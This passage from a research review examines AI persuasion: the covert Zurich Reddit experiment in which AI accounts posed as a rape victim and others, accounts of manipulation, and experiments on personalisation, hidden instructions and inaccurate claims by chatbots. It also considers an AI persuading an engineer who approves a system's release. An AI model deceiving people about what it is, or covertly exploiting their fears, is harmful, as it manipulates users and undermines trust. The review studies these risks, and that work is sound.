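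The deception caused an outcry. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologised for violating the forum's ban on AI-generated comments. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

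The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan. The university told 404 Media that the committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The lead researcher received a formal warning, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish its results. The university said its committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

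Deceiving participants can be ethical. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, researchers also hid a chatbot's incentives from the people who talked to it, but an ethics board approved the study, participants consented beforehand, and the researchers told them the chatbot's purpose afterwards. However, people who consent know they are in an experiment, which gives them some reason to be on guard. Researchers are unlikely to repeat the Zurich study soon, so most evidence on concealment will keep coming from such participants and may understate how well concealment works on everyone else.

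Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, worried that forum members who now wonder whether they are arguing with bots might stop engaging with anyone. The argument that persuasive AI defeats itself assumes that people learn to distrust the persuader. But after the Zurich experiment came to light, much of the harm fell on honest human members, because nobody could tell them apart from the machines.

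### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Jones and Bergen summarise an account by the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who describe manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Someone who changes her mind after an open argument can see why she changed it and stand by the result, but if she discovers she was manipulated, she feels played because she can't recognise her own reasons for what she did.

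Another philosopher, Michael Klenk, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In his view, it is always careless, in the sense that the manipulator wants an effective method and doesn't care whether it shows the target any good reasons. So a guilt trip counts as manipulation even if the victim sees through it. Klenk can also explain why some hidden influence is innocent. A teacher who arranges examples so that her pupils discover a proof for themselves may hide what she is doing, but she isn't manipulating them, because she chose the examples to reveal the reasons.

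According to Robert Noggle, a manipulator tries to give the target beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulator considers mistaken, such as more guilt than she deserves. A manipulator can do this openly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite Noggle to support the claim that covert influence is objectionable because its purpose is concealed. The two positions are compatible, because concealment can be what makes covert influence wrong even if some manipulation is open.

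These accounts judge the UBI experiment differently. Under the hidden-influence account, the brief remarks were plausibly manipulative because they took advantage of users' trust in an assistant whose aim they didn't know. The open conversation was not, because people could easily tell what the chatbot was doing. Under Klenk's account, both are suspect because the researchers chose the chatbot's side based on what each person already believed, so it argued for UBI to some people and against it to others, whatever the merits of the policy. Noggle's account is harder to apply because it depends on whether the persuader was trying to lead people into what it considered a mistake, and it isn't clear whose standards count when the persuader is a chatbot following instructions.

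A law that defined manipulation as hidden influence would therefore cover the remarks that moved people 0.034 standard deviations but not the conversation that moved them 0.36. Defenders of the definition could reply that this is the right result, because an open argument isn't wrong merely because it works, and that lawmakers can deal with false claims in open persuasion separately. Klenk's definition would cover more of the influence that matters, but a regulator would have to prove that an operator didn't care about giving people good reasons, which is much harder than proving that it hid its instructions.

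## Testing whether a persuader needs a model of its target

The argument that persuasive AI defeats itself ends with the case of a persuader that secretly studies its target and uses what it learns against them. A persuader can hide its purpose without studying its target, but it might still need to know a lot about them to be highly persuasive. Researchers have tested whether it does by varying how much persuaders know about the people they talk to.

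### Four levels of knowledge

Suppose a chatbot wants a woman to support a cycle lane outside her local shops. It could know more or less about her:

- **Nothing.** It sends her the same text as everyone else.
- **Demographic data.** It knows that she is 70 and retired, and guesses that she will care about safer pavements.
- **Her replies.** She says that she needs to park near the chemist, and it tells her where the disabled bays will go.
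- **Inferred beliefs and weak points.** It works out from her answers that she is afraid of depending on her children. It never mentions this, but it picks arguments that play on the fear.

Answering her question about parking is neither covert nor adversarial in itself. She raised the problem because she wanted an answer, she can see how the chatbot used what she said, and she can object again if the answer is poor. The chatbot could lie about the disabled bays, but then the harm would come from the lie. Only the inference about her fear fits the description of secretly studying someone in order to use the findings against them.

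Experiments have tested each level. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) compared fixed messages with conversations, and conversations with and without data about the participant. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2025) compared debaters with and without demographic data about their opponents. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper et al., 2026) tested whether a persuader could discover what its target knew and wanted, and whether it needed to do so to persuade them.

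### What made chatbots more persuasive

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers estimated how much each of several features added to persuasion on a 100-point scale. One feature was *post-training*, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text.

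| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a fixed 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o by its developer | 3.5 |
| Post-training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 |
| Post-training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
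| Data about the participant | 0.4 |

The figure for data about the participant (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 0.6) combines three methods. The simplest gave the chatbot the participant's initial rating and their explanation of it. The other two also used nine facts, such as age and party, to train the chatbot or to choose its replies. No method ever added more than 1 point. The average chatbot moved people by 9.4 points, so the data increased persuasion by about a twentieth.

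Knowing about people may still help a persuader, because every chatbot in the comparison could read what participants wrote, and people discussing immigration soon mention what bothers them about it. The 0.4 points are the gain from adding the data to what the chatbots could already learn this way. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than fixed messages, but nine minutes of conversation also has room for more arguments than a 200-word message, so we can't credit the whole gain to the chatbot's replies to what participants said. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customised messages nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

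The post-training for persuasion also relied on a model of how listeners in general respond, not a model of any particular person. It worked best when a second model, trained on many earlier conversations, predicted which reply would change the participant's mind.

The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims the chatbot made. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation between experimental conditions. Telling the chatbot to be persuasive worked better than two strategies that depend more on the individual: arguing from the listener's own moral values, and asking about the listener's experiences before making a case.

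Making more claims probably reduced accuracy. Automated fact-checking rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate, but when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but did not persuade people any better. A regulator who looked only for secret profiles would miss the more important feature of these persuaders, their claims, which an auditor can check without access to anyone's profile.

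### Debaters, canvassers and a slower AI

Experienced human persuaders should be hard to beat if persuasion depends mainly on understanding the other person. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in their 2026 experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations and produced the 13.9-point effect. All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and the AI had instructions to argue with information.

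| Persuader | Preparation or limits | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 earlier conversations | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours | 9.7 |
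| AI held to human speed and length | 55 words per reply, after 92 seconds | About 9.7 |
| AI | 294 words per reply, in under a second | 13.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see how much each of their past conversations had persuaded the other person, and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards, they made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation but became only 1 point more persuasive, which could be due to chance. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

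When the AI had to write human-length replies at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. The limits did not change what the AI knew about the participant, so its lead probably came from how much it could say rather than from insight into people. But a 55-word reply also leaves less room to address someone's particular worry, and participants felt less understood by the slower AI, by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale. The experiment can't rule out that responding to the individual also contributed to the lead.

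The human persuaders' own accounts support the same conclusion. They reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts in 71 percent of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts. However, the persuaders chose their own approaches, so the two sets of conversations may have differed in other ways.

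Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why making many claims is persuasive. One is that a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to include arguments that a particular person finds convincing. Suppose there are 40 possible arguments for a policy, and each person finds a different four convincing. A persuader who knows nothing about the person and makes 12 of the arguments will include 1.2 convincing ones on average. One who makes 37 will include 3.7 on average. A persuader who knows the person could make only the four that convince them.

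If this explanation is correct, a model of the target helps a persuader a lot when it has little room to argue, and hardly at all when it can say nearly everything. Hidden persuaders tend to have little room. In the eight-week experiment on universal basic income, for example, the arguments the assistant slipped in were typically 54 words long. Persuaders that hide might therefore tend to model their targets after all, because a persuader that can say only a sentence or two has more reason to choose its words carefully.

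### Persuading people without working out what they want

*Theory of mind* is the ability to understand people's behaviour in terms of what they believe and want. Moore and colleagues designed a game to test whether a language model uses this ability to plan how to persuade someone. In the game, the persuader wants the target to choose one of three policy proposals.

Suppose the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. The target initially prefers C because she doesn't know everything about the proposals. If she learned all the facts, she would choose B. She will choose A only if the persuader tells her two particular facts and withholds others, so making every possible claim fails. In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, while in others it had to find out.

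In the first experiment, the target was a bot that believed whatever it was told about the proposals and always chose the one that best fitted its values. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information. In the second, people played the target with values the researchers assigned them. In the third, people used their own values. The table shows how often the persuader won. The AI was OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025.

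| Target | Persuader | Had to find out what the target knew and valued | Could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

When o3 had to find out what the bot wanted, it won no more often than a persuader revealing facts at random would have. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), an earlier paper on the same game, found a similar weakness in an older model. Yet o3 won about half its games against people with assigned values while asking them about their knowledge or values only 0.4 times per game. It told them 4.4 facts per game, compared with 1.9 from human persuaders.

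Moore and colleagues also worked out what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts as people did. It would have sided with o3 in only 2 percent of the games in which o3 had to find out what people with assigned values wanted. But by those values, people's choices were never worse than the bot's, and in 19 percent of games they were better. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its original choice, whereas people may have switched as a favour to the persuader. People also volunteered information that o3 would otherwise have had to ask for.

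So o3 could persuade people without working out what they wanted, but it could also make good use of that information when given it. Against the bot, its success rate rose from 6 to 65 percent, with about 200 games in each condition. The rise from 43 to 94 percent with people's own values is much less certain, because it compares 10 wins in 23 games with 17 in 18. The researchers excluded more than half of the games in that experiment, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match their stated values. With looser exclusion criteria, the rise was no longer statistically significant.

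An assistant that remembers months of conversations is closer to o3 when it could see what its target valued than to o3 when it had to find out. Newer models may also be better at asking people what they value. The experiment shows that a model can persuade without detailed knowledge of its target, but it also gives reason to expect that such knowledge would help.

### The evidence for personalisation

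Salvi and colleagues' 2025 experiment is probably the best-known evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive. In it, 900 people spent about ten minutes debating social and political questions with either GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.

The researchers compared each kind of opponent with a human who had no data. Participants who faced GPT-4 with data had 81 percent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards (95% confidence interval 26 to 161). The odds were 22 percent higher for those who faced GPT-4 without data and 16 percent lower for those who faced humans with data, but chance could explain both differences.

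The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the personal data than without it, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, report that a calculation error produced this result. They now estimate that the data raised the odds by 49 percent, with a confidence interval from −3 to 128 percent. The experiment is therefore compatible with both no benefit from the data and a very large one.

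Earlier research on *microtargeting*, which means tailoring messages to individuals or small groups, was also divided:

- Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found in four studies with 1,788 people that messages ChatGPT had matched to a reader's psychological profile had more influence than generic ones. Some of their measures were ratings of how persuasive a message was, rather than changes of opinion.
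- Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found an advantage for political adverts tailored to people's personalities.
- Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no advantage for messages that GPT-4 tailored to demographic and political data.

As a control, Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 tailor some messages to *false* information about the reader. Messages based on correct data moved people by 4.8 points, messages based on false data by 3.1 points, and the best generic message by 6.2 points. Only the difference between the generic message and the falsely tailored one was statistically significant. Using more facts about a person didn't help either. One possible reason is that demographic data is a poor guide to individuals, so a message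 for "a retired Republican" may target a stereotype the reader doesn't fit. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that better models or methods might still show an advantage from tailoring, and said their result might be a lower bound.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment in which a chatbot used data that people had not chosen to reveal. Twenty-four participants wore virtual-reality headsets while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size and was told to infer their state and adapt its tone without saying so. Participants learned about this only halfway through the session. Before they knew, they rated the chatbot 1.4 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. Across the whole session, they moved towards its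 position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without it.

This is the most direct test of secretly reading a target, and it found a benefit. But the chatbot received either both the heart-rate data and the instructions to adapt, or neither, so the instructions alone might have produced the benefit. The chatbot did ask fewer questions when it had both. Giving it the same instructions with another person's heart rate would have separated the effect of the data from that of the instructions, much as Hackenburg and Margetts did with false profiles.

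In both this experiment and the debates by Salvi and colleagues, the chatbot could write only one or two sentences at a time. That fits the idea that knowing the target matters more when there is less room to argue. But this is only weak evidence, because the fixed messages that Hackenburg and Margetts used were also fairly short, at about 200 words, and tailoring didn't make them more persuasive.

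The studies also bear on whether a persuader has to keep its model of the target secret. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that adverts tailored to people's personality kept an advantage over untailored ones even when pop-ups warned people about the tailoring. In the headset experiment, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive after they learned about the data, but their opinions didn't move detectably less. The disclosure always came halfway through, so the ratings may also have fallen because people were tired of arguing.

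### How much depends on the model and the goal

The instruction to argue with information doesn't make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. In their first experiment, the instruction made Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 slightly more persuasive, by 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points. But it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, raising the share of people on its side by 12.7 points, compared with 17.1 points when it was simply told to persuade. Averaged over the four models, the instruction made no clear difference.

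The models also differed in how persuasive they were. Claude Sonnet 4 raised support by 22.4 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Grok 4 raised it by 18.8 points and a campaign video by 13.5. The largest test of personalisation used models from May 2025 or earlier, so its 0.4-point result might not apply to later ones. A model that chooses arguments better might use the same data more effectively.

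Results also depend on whether the goal is agreement or action. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI asked people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Arguing with information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures (16.2 points). The best strategy for signatures (23.7 points) let the model choose among several techniques as the conversation developed, although its lead over the next best was small.

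Across the strategies and models tested, success at changing attitudes was unrelated to success at getting signatures. The main studies of personalisation measured attitudes, so we can't infer from them how much personal data would help a persuader who wants a signature, a payment or a password.

For petitions, knowing whether the target already supports the cause could help a persuader a lot. The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but it gained signatures mainly among people who already did. A campaign collecting signatures can find out whether someone agrees with it by asking, without a secret profile.

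### What short chats with strangers leave out

The 0.4-point average understates the case for detailed modelling. In most of these experiments, a stranger spent a few minutes talking to a paid participant and knew at most a handful of facts about them. A friend knows which topics make someone defensive, whose opinion they respect and when they are too tired to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. An AI assistant with a long memory might gain some of a friend's advantages.

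Averages over thousands of people are also a suitable measure for a campaign that needs many votes. Someone who needs to persuade one official, or one engineer who can approve a system's release, might spend months learning about that person. An average gain of 0.4 points from the information in a survey form is poor evidence of what those months would achieve.

Simulations weakly support this case. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), language models were significantly more persuasive in debates with simulated people when they could read each person's full profile. But another model scored the debates, and the profile may cover nearly everything about a simulated person, while real people have moods and memories that no profile records.

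In the closest experiment with real people, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had access to earlier conversations in one group, a summary of a long questionnaire in another, and no information about the participants in the third.

People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but personalisation did not increase this closeness or make them more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a task on the last day. The group whose chatbot had a memory did accept somewhat more of its plausible suggestions (0.17 standard deviations), and the amount they revealed about themselves grew faster from day to day. Both findings came from exploratory analyses, so they need to be replicated. If they hold up, a chatbot's memory may lead people to reveal more, which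 gives it more to remember.

The chatbot in this study gave advice rather than promoting a position, and people used it for only five days. An assistant can be very influential even without any personal data. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 407 people and a fictional scenario, an AI assistant was more persuasive than an expert even when it didn't tailor its messages.

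### An experiment on long acquaintance

To test the case for detailed modelling, researchers could recruit people who had used the same assistant for at least six months and who agreed to let the study use its memory of them. The assistant would argue for a policy that the participant had no strong feelings about. The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of four versions:

- The assistant has no memory of the participant.
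- It has its real memory of the participant.
- It has its memory of a different user of similar age and politics.
- It has its real memory, and the participant first sees the notes it will use.

In every version, the assistant could respond to what the participant said during the conversation. It would use its notes only to choose arguments, because mentioning a detail from another user's notes, such as a dog the participant doesn't own, could reveal the swap. Comparing the participant's own notes with another user's would show what knowledge of the individual adds, apart from the effect of telling the assistant to personalise. To test whether that knowledge has to be secret to be useful, the experiment would also compare hidden notes with visible ones.

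The researchers should also limit replies to about 50 words in half of the conversations. If making many claims can compensate for not knowing someone, memory should help more when replies are short. They should measure an action as well as an attitude, and ask everyone again a month later.

If answers varied as much as in the British disclosure trial, the study would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point gain from memory. Detecting a gain of 0.43 points, the average in the 2025 experiments, would take about 34,000 per group. Detecting a 2-point difference between the gains in short and long conversations would take four times as many people in total as detecting the 2-point gain itself.

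Even this experiment would not test the most worrying use of a model of the target, which is to exploit the person's fears. No ethics board should let an assistant play on a volunteer's fear of depending on her children. Researchers can test whether an assistant uses what it knows about someone to choose better arguments, but evidence on how well it could persuade people by exploiting their fears will have to come mainly from investigations of real fraud and abuse, where victims were not randomly assigned.
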